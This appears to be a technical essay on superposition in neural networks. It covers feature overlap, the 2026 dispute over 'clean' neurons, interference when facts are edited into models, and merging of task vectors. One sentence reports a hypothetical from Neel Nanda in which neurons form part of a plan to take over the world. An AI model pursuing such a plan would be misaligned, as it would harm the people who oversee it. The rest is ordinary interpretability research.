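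Finding recognisable meanings for the directions in a dictionary doesn't prove much either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights. For 100 directions from each autoencoder, a larger language model described when the direction was active, then used that description to judge whether words in new examples had been highlighted correctly. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained original. They did no better than chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input vectors with fresh noise for every token.

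This may be because text is itself a sparse mixture of features, and a random network largely preserves this structure. However, the directions from randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

Shi and colleagues report a similar problem with autoencoders themselves. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Finding nearly perpendicular directions with plausible descriptions is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned a quasi-orthogonal code.

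### Related features overlap on purpose

If directions were arranged at random, "beautiful" would be no closer to "soft" than to "expensive". Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models arrange them this way by comparing the models with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The analysis used 32 of the survey's scales.

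Kozlowski and Boutyline computed a vector for each of the 360 words by averaging the hidden states from four short prompts about it. To get each scale's direction, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. They used a middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B and an earlier layer of Llama 3.2 3B.

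On every scale, a word's position along the scale's direction correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The overlap between two scales' directions also closely tracked how strongly the survey ratings on those scales correlated. For example, if people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the directions for those two scales overlap in the model.

These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce. If all 32 directions were perpendicular, any three principal components would account for 9.4 percent of their variance. The first three accounted for more than 45 percent in the 3B model and more than 33 percent in the 70B model. If the directions have equal length, these shares imply a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.22 in the 3B model and 0.15 in the 70B model. Random directions at the two models' widths of 3,072 and 8,192 would give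 0.018 and 0.011, so the typical overlap in the larger model is at least 13 times the random value.

The overlap also affected the model's answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the hidden state h at the positions of a word by adding a multiple of a scale's direction f:

$$h' = h + 0.33\,\|h\|\, f$$

They then asked the model which end of a different scale it associated the word with more. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, makes the model more likely to call it "soft". The effect on the other scale was roughly proportional to the overlap between the two directions. Both this side effect and the effect on the steered scale were much weaker in the 70B model, so the weaker side effects are not good evidence that the larger model's features are more separate.

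These results don't rule out perpendicular features at a finer level. The direction from "ugly" to "beautiful" may combine a general good–bad feature with one specific to appearance, and the direction from "hard" to "soft" may contain the same good–bad feature. The two directions would then overlap even if all the underlying features were perpendicular to each other. But steering a model along one of these directions will still change the other scales.

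Prieto and colleagues showed how training can produce such overlaps, using Wikipedia networks whose features are 10,000 common words. Some words regularly appear together, so these features have realistic correlations, unlike the artificial features in the earlier toy models.

When features are correlated, letting their vectors overlap can reduce the total squared length a network needs. A network that filters out interference with ReLUs needs a vector of length about 1 for each of the M features, so the squared lengths add up to about M. But if the correlations are so strong that the data vary in only d dimensions, a purely linear network can recover every feature with squared lengths that add up to only d. Each feature's vector is too short to recover the feature's strength alone, and the overlaps with correlated features supply the rest. For 10,000 words and a width of 1,000, the total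 would be 10,000 for the ReLU network and 1,000 for the linear one. Real text is only approximately this low-dimensional, so a network can combine the two methods, using ReLUs to remove the remaining interference.

At a width of 200, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues used weight decay. At a width of 1,000, the vectors for the months lay roughly on a circle in calendar order, matching how often the months appear together in text. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions cancel out, so "December" no longer helps to recover "Christmas".

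A simpler experiment shows how this depends on the number of dimensions. The data consisted of 12 features with circular correlations, like those of the months. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with between six and ten arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the earlier toy model, and those with 12 made them all perpendicular.

In Liu and colleagues' networks, by contrast, weight decay reduced superposition. Their features were independent, so a network could shorten its vectors only by dropping some features. When features are correlated, a network can shorten its vectors by having features share directions. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't determine how much features overlap.

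### The dispute over "clean" neurons

In October 2026, a dispute began over whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire who had helped develop this standard account, argued in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis.

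The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that the network stores unrelated concepts in one neuron because they rarely occur together. Cammarata now proposes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

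Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for a pattern in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones, which may end up far from the original. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata attributes other apparent mixing of meanings to poor architecture and weak tools. In the last layer of InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were.

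The main estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which examined neuron poles. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

The blogger thezvi points out that the 90 percent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023, though some coverage compared the two. A new audit of GPT-2 XL allows a better comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. Even the increase from 1.7 to 70 percent partly reflects better tools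 and a different idea of what counts as one meaning.

That definition drew one of the main objections. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. With enough freedom in choosing a description, one can find something shared by almost any two things. A stricter test is to write the description first and then check whether it predicts what else activates the neuron and what doesn't.

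Nanda also doubted that understanding individual neurons would guarantee a complete understanding of a model. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) covers two other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models.

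A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Curt Tigges and coauthors, followed in November. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the companion paper argues that few neurons matter at any one time, that most neurons are active in only one kind of context for one kind of reason, and that automatically written descriptions predict when they are active. Given Heap and colleagues' results for autoencoders, the last argument would be much stronger with a comparison to the neurons of a randomised network.

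inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, describes the test behind the first argument. Tigges and coauthors used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and set the others to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

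### What clean neurons imply for the hidden state

The audits concern neurons inside the feed-forward layers, which are not interchangeable with the hidden-state directions that quasi-orthogonality usually refers to. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training. The hidden state between layers has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues make this point about word vectors, noting that we could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the output.

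As shown earlier, rotated perpendicular features can also make neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives two other explanations for polysemantic neurons: nonlinear representations, and representations composed of parts that are not separate features. If Cammarata is right about the cat and car neuron, the best-known example for one popular argument for superposition no longer supports it, but the argument from the number of features is unaffected.

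That argument would be stronger if every neuron had exactly one meaning, different from all the others. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600 and 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and each neuron writes to the hidden state along its own value vector. With one meaning per neuron, a single layer would write 6,400 different features into 1,600 dimensions, and by the Welch bound at least one pair of their directions would overlap by 0.022 or more. For all 307,200 neurons together, the bound rises to 0.025. The only way to avoid overlap would be for most neurons to duplicate each other's meaning or to write combinations of a much smaller set of features.

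Cammarata's explanation does change how we should interpret some of the overlap. Suppose the directions for cat faces and car fronts share a V-shape component v:

$$a_{\text{cat}} = 0.6v + 0.8u_1, \qquad a_{\text{car}} = 0.6v + 0.8u_2$$

where v, u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular. The two directions overlap by 0.36. A neuron that reads along v responds equally to both and correctly reports a V shape. The overlap only becomes interference if a later layer reads a_cat and treats the result as evidence of a cat. As with the scales of Kozlowski and Boutyline, a large overlap may reflect shared meaning and not a lack of space.

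inneratom-ai extended the companion paper's test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent, which bears on how many features are active at once. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

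The width d rises only about eightfold, from 640 to 5,376. For random directions, this would reduce the typical overlap by about two thirds. But typical interference depends on √(k/d), where k is the number of active features. If k grew in line with the number of neurons needed, interference would increase by about half, even though the directions were closer to perpendicular. This is a rough illustration, because neurons contribute with different strengths and later layers can remove what earlier layers added.

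## What happens when facts are added to a trained model

Measurements on a trained model can show that directions overlap, but not that the overlap does harm. To test for harm, researchers add facts to the model and check how the rest of its knowledge changes. They either edit one weight matrix directly or train the whole model further.

### Writing one fact into a matrix

Direct editing treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory like the one described earlier. The key lists the activity of each neuron in that layer. Editing methods usually read it at the last token of the subject, such as "Darrieux" in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French". To find the new value, they adjust the layer's output by gradient descent until the model gives the desired answer.

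Call the new key k_e and the new value v_e. The matrix currently returns W k_e, so its output for this key has to change by δ = v_e − W k_e. If the key has length 1, the simplest update is

$$W' = W + \delta\, k_e^{\top}$$

The new key k_e now returns v_e. An old key k_j returns its previous output plus (k_e · k_j)δ, so if the dot product of the two keys is 0.1, the output for the old fact shifts by 10 percent of δ.

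ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, takes the old keys into account. Among all matrices that return v_e for the new key, it picks the one that disturbs the outputs for the old keys least, measured by the sum of squared changes. Let C be the sum of the products k_j k_jᵀ over the old keys. Minimising under the constraint shows that (W′ − W)C must equal some vector times k_eᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C, and choosing the vector so that W′k_e = v_e, gives

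$$W' = W + \delta\, \frac{(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top}}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}$$

The fraction works like the readout vectors in the "cat" and "happy" example. Its inner product with the new key is 1, and it avoids the directions that old keys use most. But it can't be perpendicular to every old key if the old keys span the whole space.

### Interference under repeated editing

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens to the other facts when someone applies this update again and again. Each edit changes the output for an old key k_j by p(k_e, k_j)δ, where

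$$p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}$$

After n edits, the total interference is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\, \delta_i$$

The same formula applies to facts that were themselves edits, except that only later edits disturb them. The oldest edits therefore suffer most.

The coefficient p measures how much the two facts' keys overlap after whitening, which rescales the space so that the old keys vary equally in every direction. In the whitened space, p is the cosine between the two keys times the ratio of their lengths, so swapping the two facts can change its value.

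The linear accumulation of interference that Hu and colleagues describe is the worst case. If every p has a size of 0.02, it takes 50 edits for the interference to become as large as the change from a single edit when all the changes point the same way, and 2,500 when the signs are random and the changes unrelated. The changes can also get larger over time, because the editor calculates each δ from a matrix that earlier edits have disturbed.

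Hu and colleagues measured p on 128 facts that all 11 of their models could complete correctly. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families. In every layer of every model, p was nonzero for some pairs of different facts. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. In two Llama models, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

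They also found that the kurtosis of p tended to be higher in larger models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and a few extreme values. They interpret this as a sign of weaker superposition, but kurtosis does not measure the size of the overlaps, because doubling every p would leave it unchanged.

Their lists of the largest overlaps in the first layer are better evidence for the claim that larger models separate keys more effectively. The twentieth-largest value was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. However, the number of items compared stayed fixed, as it did with the token vectors.

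The largest overlaps probably arise because the subjects share a last token. In GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had a p of 1.00, including one about "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" and another about "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that these facts are closely related, but the subjects in each pair also end in the same letters or digits. The key comes from the subject's last token, which GPT-J's first feed-forward layer processes before attention has added any context, so two subjects with the same last token must have identical keys. These overlaps therefore reflect the choice of layer more than how the model organises knowledge. They still matter in practice, because an edit in this layer that made Mayakovsky a native French speaker would also make Bukovsky one.

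Finally, Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts. That confidence fell until the model had forgotten them. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their derivation shows that interference would vanish if every p were zero. But they did not compare facts with high and low overlap in the forgetting test, so its results can't show how much of the damage overlap caused.

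### Projecting edits away from old knowledge

If overlap causes the damage, removing the overlapping part of each edit should prevent it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) does this with a projection. Suppose the old key is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), like the vectors for "cat" and "happy". Removing the part of the new key that lies along the old one and rescaling the rest gives b = (0, 1.25), the readout vector for "happy" in that example. The update W + δbᵀ then stores the new fact without changing the old one.

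This requires a larger weight change. Here b has a length of 1.25, but if the two keys overlapped by 0.99, it would need a length of about 7.

In a real model, Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a table K₀. They then look for the directions that none of these keys use, called the null space, and build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. Any change of the form ΔP leaves the preserved facts alone, because

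$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

The algorithm chooses Δ to fit the new facts while keeping both the weight change and its effect on earlier edits small.

The guarantee is exact only if some directions are completely unused. In practice hardly any directions are, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if the corresponding eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys.

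The AlphaEdit paper tested 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model rates the new answer as more probable than the old one. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT, a 2023 method that extends ROME to batches. The gap was small in GPT-J, where AlphaEdit reached 99.8 percent and MEMIT 98.6 percent. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks stayed near their original level through 3,000 edits, whereas other methods had brought them close to zero by 2,000.

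Knowledge about similar subjects did not survive as well. Specificity in Llama 3 fell from 89.5 percent before editing to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 percent with MEMIT. We would expect the keys of similar subjects to overlap most, so this fits the overlap explanation.

Longer tests show that the protection has limits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) matched the original efficacy and specificity scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000.

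| Efficacy in percent | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50 percent, so by 5,000 edits all four models had lost the new facts. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score also fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

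Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the null space. That would explain the decline but not GPT-J's return to 97.8 percent, and they leave open whether that recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The edited models produced incoherent text even where the probability scores looked good. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

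Some failures are probably unrelated to overlap. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was only 48.9 percent in Phi-3 and 45.3 percent in Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these models' layers aren't built the way the method assumes. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, so a change in the weights doesn't change the hidden state proportionally.

### The same facts, all at once or one after another

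*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adding facts to Llama 3 8B Instruct. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits applied one after another, but the model still worked after 10,000 edits calculated in a single batch. The facts were the same, so higher overlap between the new subjects can't explain the difference.

A batch calculation finds one weight change that fits all the new facts and the old ones together, so it can compensate for their overlaps. Liu and colleagues show that a sequential method can give exactly the same result, apart from rounding errors. It keeps a running total A of the products kkᵀ, covering both the preserved keys and every new key so far. Their formula simplifies to

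$$W' = W + \lambda\,(v - W k)\,k^{\top} A^{-1}$$

where k and v are the latest key and value, A already includes k, and λ sets how much weight the new facts carry.

Their analysis of how large the weights can become helps explain the difference. Methods that ignore earlier edits, such as basic MEMIT, can add a change of similar size every time, so the upper limit on the weights grows linearly with the number of edits. AlphaEdit and similar methods include the earlier keys in the matrix they invert, which grows in proportion to the number of edits. Edit number t therefore adds at most about 1/t, and the limit grows logarithmically, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. For the batch solution, the limit stays constant. These worst-case limits apply to the size of the weights and don't predict how much a model forgets.

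Overlap between keys still matters because it makes damage possible, though the editing procedure determines how much occurs. If all the keys were perpendicular after whitening and the target values were the same either way, adding the facts one by one with basic MEMIT would give the same matrix as adding them together.

### Growing weights

Several studies attribute the damage to growing weights instead. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that all four editing methods tested on GPT-2 XL increased the norm, or overall size, of the edited matrix while the other matrices stayed the same. Scores on other tasks fell at the same time. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one matrix in GPT-J from about 106 to 20,947.

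Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain how this can do harm. The hidden state is the sum of what all the layers write to it, so a layer with a much larger output can outweigh the others. Their method, ENCORE, limits the growth of the norm and stops fitting each new fact before the model overfits to it. With it, they made 10,000 edits without reducing performance on other tasks.

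This result suggests that large updates cause much of the damage, but it doesn't rule out overlap as a cause. Interference is the product of update size and overlap, so halving either one halves it. If the accumulated change is 200 times as strong as a layer's original output, an overlap of 0.01 adds interference twice as strong as that output. The two causes are also linked. In the projection example, storing a fact whose key resembled an old one took a larger weight change.

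More edits don't always do more damage. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines editing methods that share a normalisation step, testing two of them with 20,000 edits and a third with 2,000. It compares the same late edits with and without the earlier ones, and finds that the earlier edits made the later ones more stable. If each edit only added interference, the earlier edits should have made the later ones less stable.

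To isolate the effect of overlap, an experiment would have to compare facts with similar keys to facts with dissimilar keys, while keeping the number of edits and the size of each change the same. AlphaEdit changes both the overlap and the size of the updates. ENCORE limits the size of the updates but does not choose facts by their overlap. Liu and colleagues compare different procedures on the same facts.

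### Varying the similarity of the facts

*Attention Is Not Retention* varies similarity directly, though in a much simpler memory than a language model. Zahn and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model to turn each fact into a key of 384 numbers, then added all the key-value products into a single matrix. They queried the matrix for each fact and counted how often the returned vector was closest to the right answer.

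With facts from similar templates, whose keys had an average overlap of about 0.7, recall collapsed almost immediately:

| Stored facts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 40% | 20% | 5% | 4% | 1.3% |

Zahn and colleagues then varied the templates to change the overlap. When the overlap averaged 0.34, accuracy fell to 50 percent with about 20 facts. When it was above 0.6, five facts or fewer were enough. They could not get the overlap below 0.3 with such templates, although their collection of 16,309 facts from Wikipedia had an average overlap of about 0.10.

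Key overlap can't be the only cause of such an early collapse. With random values, a memory of this size would still answer almost every question correctly at five facts, even if all the keys overlapped by 0.7. The percentages in the table correspond to only one or two correct answers at every size, as we would expect if the memory returned the same one or two answers to every question. This could happen if the answers' vectors also resemble each other, so that the memory nearly always returns the answer whose vector is closest to their average.

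In another of their experiments, they stored 100 facts in a memory and then changed ten of them. Afterward, the memory got none of the changed facts and 1.1 percent of the others right. They attribute these errors to the updates, but the memory had probably lost most of the facts before the updates, because a similar memory with 75 facts and no updates got only 1.3 percent right.

Zahn and colleagues also answer the objection that high-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. They calculate that 7,000 dimensions could hold about 40 million directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, but argue that training can't use this room to store facts. A model predicts well by giving similar things similar vectors, whereas exact recall requires different vectors for different facts.

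Zahn and colleagues are right that a model may not use all the room it has, but the conflict need not be as severe as they suggest. Predicting the next word after "the capital of France is" also requires a model to tell Paris from Lyon. Later layers can turn similar inputs into more distinct keys, and Hu and colleagues found that most keys were close to perpendicular after whitening. Zahn and colleagues' experiments used sentence embeddings directly as keys, without processing to make them more distinct, and their argument does not cover what a language model learns in pre-training.

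### Training the whole model on new facts

Further training changes all the weights at once, so no single key or matrix contains the new fact. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They took real facts, such as that dogs can run, and replaced each concept's name with a made-up word so that the models could not already know the answers.

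Researchers trained models on each concept together with 100 others, choosing either the most similar, moderately similar or least similar concepts. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the concepts' facts. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answer was 57.5 percent after training with the most similar concepts, 67.2 percent with moderately similar ones and 75.9 percent with the least similar. The order was the same in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B-Base.

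This test was too easy for Llama 3.1 8B, whose three averages of 85.1, 85.8 and 86.7 percent were close to the highest it could reach in this set-up. Yao and colleagues therefore sharpened the contrast by using only the 20 most similar, middle or least similar concepts, repeated to keep the amount of training text the same. The gap then appeared early, peaked halfway through training and narrowed towards the end. They describe the effect at this size as mainly slower learning, but their overview of final results still shows a gap, with 78.1 percent for the most similar group and 88.9 percent for the least similar.

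Similar concepts may also share words, which could itself confuse a model. To test this, Yao and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with groups whose answers shared no words with the target's, and matched the kinds of relation in each group. Similar concepts still reduced the probability of the right answer by 11.6 percentage points compared with dissimilar ones. Shared words helped slightly. This is close to the controlled comparison that the editing studies lack, because the amount of text and the types of fact stayed the same while similarity changed. But Yao and colleagues measured similarity between descriptions, not between directions inside the trained model, so the link to overlap remains indirect.

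Related knowledge can also make learning easier. GPT-2 Large later scored 63.7 percent higher on synonyms and antonyms after training on category relations, such as which concepts are kinds of animal, than after training on unrelated biographies.

A model can also forget old facts that aren't closely similar to the new ones. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large a set of recent real-world facts and then trained it on biographies of invented people. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the earlier facts fell from 92.2 to 40.0 percent. When it had to produce the answer itself, it was right 1.9 percent of the time.

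Mixing some of the old material into the later training prevented much of this loss. When it included the material for a random 10 percent of the old concepts, accuracy on the harder test was 60.9 percent instead of 1.9 percent. The other 90 percent of concepts were not repeated, so most of the facts that survived must have been among them. The loss therefore looks more like a general shift in the model's behaviour, which a small sample of old material can limit. Separate interference between individual old and new facts would not produce this pattern.

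## When perpendicular tasks still interfere

Fine-tuning a model on a new skill or new facts changes weights throughout the network. Researchers often compare two such changes, called task vectors, by the cosine between them, which is usually close to zero. The tasks can still interfere, because the cosine doesn't measure how sensitive one task is to the weights that the other changes. Many people nonetheless take a near-zero cosine as a sign that the tasks don't disturb each other.

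### Task vectors and merged models

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned separate copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks. These included handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB) and two collections of satellite images. To merge the copies into one model, they added all the task vectors τ (fine-tuned minus original weights) to the original weights θ₀:

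$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_T)$$

Here T is the number of tasks and α is a scaling factor tuned on separate data. Merging two tasks kept 98.9 percent of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight tasks kept 91.2 percent.

Most pairs of task vectors had cosines close to zero. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this lets the vectors combine with minimal interference. The largest cosines were between the three tasks that involve reading digits and between the two satellite tasks.

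*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that merging requires only "weight disentanglement", which means that adding task B's vector doesn't change the model's output on task A's data. This condition concerns the model's outputs, and two task vectors can be orthogonal without meeting it.

### How one task's vector changes another task's loss

Let L_A be the loss on task A's data, and let θ_A = θ₀ + τ_A be the weights after fine-tuning on A. If τ_B is small enough, adding it changes the loss by about

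$$L_A(\theta_A + \tau_B) - L_A(\theta_A) \approx g_A \cdot \tau_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau_B^{\top} H_A\, \tau_B$$

The gradient g_A gives the slope of A's loss along each weight, and the matrix H_A gives the curvature, or how quickly those slopes change. If fine-tuning on A has reached a minimum, the gradient is zero and only the curvature term remains. Neither term contains the inner product of τ_A and τ_B. Task B harms task A when it moves weights that A's loss is sensitive to, whatever the angle between the two vectors.

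Take a model with two weights that both start at zero, and suppose task A's loss is

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + 5\,w_2^2$$

The curvature along the second weight is 10. Fine-tuning on A moves the weights to (1, 0), where the loss is zero, so τ_A = (1, 0). If task B has the vector τ_B = (0, 1), it is perpendicular to τ_A, but adding it moves the weights to (1, 1) and raises A's loss from 0 to 5. Fine-tuning on A did not change the second weight because it already had the best value, even though A depends on it heavily. If the curvature were 0.1 instead of 10, adding τ_B would raise A's loss by only 0.05.

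Even if the curvature had the same value h in every direction, perpendicular vectors would still interfere. Adding τ_B in full to θ_A would raise A's loss by ½h times the squared length of τ_B, whatever the angle between the two task vectors. Halving τ_B would therefore cut the increase to a quarter.

A control experiment by Ilharco and colleagues shows that a model is more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. In the smallest CLIP model they tested, subtracting a task's vector reduced accuracy on that task from 48.3 to 24.0 percent on average. Subtracting a random vector with the same length in each layer reduced it only to 45.7 percent. Apparently, moving the weights in most random directions has little effect on accuracy, while fine-tuning moves them in directions that have a larger effect.

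Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, derive a similar condition for the model's output. To first order, task B leaves the output for an input x from task A unchanged when

$$\tau_B \cdot J(x) = 0$$

where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. So τ_B has to be perpendicular to this gradient for every input from A, and being perpendicular to τ_A doesn't guarantee that. They prove that the condition holds if the two tasks use entirely separate internal features. Such a model would also have perpendicular weight columns, so they describe orthogonality as a clue to disentanglement and not a direct cause. When tasks share features, the guarantee fails.

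They also propose OrthoReg, a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change towards being perpendicular to one another and having length 1. In the largest CLIP model, it raised the merged model's accuracy on eight tasks from 84.1 to 88.2 percent. As a share of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, that was a rise from 89.2 to 100.1 percent, which they interpret as almost no interference. But these figures imply that the separate models' accuracy fell from roughly 94 to 88 percent, so more than half of the relative gain came from those models getting worse. The penalty also limits the length of the weight changes, which would reduce the curvature term at any angle.

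### Does the cosine predict how well models merge?

*No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each specialist's improvement over the original model survived merging, across eight image tasks. It found no clear correlation between the share that survived and the cosine between that task's vector and the merged vector. Tasks with very similar cosines kept very different shares of their improvement.

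McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, reports successful merging alongside low cosines. Two copies of Qwen3-8B learned through reinforcement learning to operate simulated apps, one on easy tasks and the other on harder ones. Their task vectors had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10, and merged models did as well as a model trained on both sets. However, the test had only 168 tasks, and the trained models solved between 12 and 16 percent of them. Each specialist's score was also statistically indistinguishable from the jointly trained model's, so the experiment could hardly have detected moderate damage from merging.

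McClendon also points out that published findings conflict. In an experiment by Xiong and colleagues (2024), increasing the cosine similarity between task vectors made the merged model collapse, although each specialist model performed as well as before. High overlap can therefore cause harm, but this doesn't imply that low overlap prevents it.

### What one cosine hides

A single cosine over billions of weights adds up the inner products from all the layers, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Suppose two tasks change one layer in the same direction and another in opposite directions, all by equal amounts. The overall cosine is then zero, although the cosines within the layers are 1 and −1.

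Overlap can also disappear within a single layer. A layer's weight change is a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into parts of the form σuvᵀ. Each part measures how much of the direction v is in the layer's input and writes σ times that amount along the direction u. If task 1 contributes one such part and task 2 another, both with σ = 1, the cosine between the two changes is

$$(u_1 \cdot u_2)\,(v_1 \cdot v_2)$$

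When v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, this is zero even if u₁ and u₂ are identical. Both tasks then write along the same direction, and they interfere with each other on any input that has components along both v₁ and v₂.

In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) therefore measure interference in each layer using the inner products between different tasks' u vectors and between their v vectors. In a small CLIP model with 20 tasks, interference was highest in the early layers.

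Their merging method first keeps only the strongest 1/T of the parts of each task's matrix, where T is the number of tasks. It then replaces the remaining u vectors with the nearest set of exactly perpendicular directions, and does the same for the v vectors. The first step is needed because an n-by-n layer has room for only n perpendicular directions. Each task can have up to n u vectors, so eight tasks can have up to 8n. Keeping an eighth of each task's vectors reduces the total to at most n.

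An ablation on a medium-sized CLIP model shows that the two steps work much better together. The figures are the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate models' accuracy.

| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the task vectors | 79.6 | 75.9 | 70.8 |
| Keeping only the strongest parts | 79.6 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Making the directions perpendicular | 84.8 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
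| Both steps | 93.9 | 91.0 | 86.5 |

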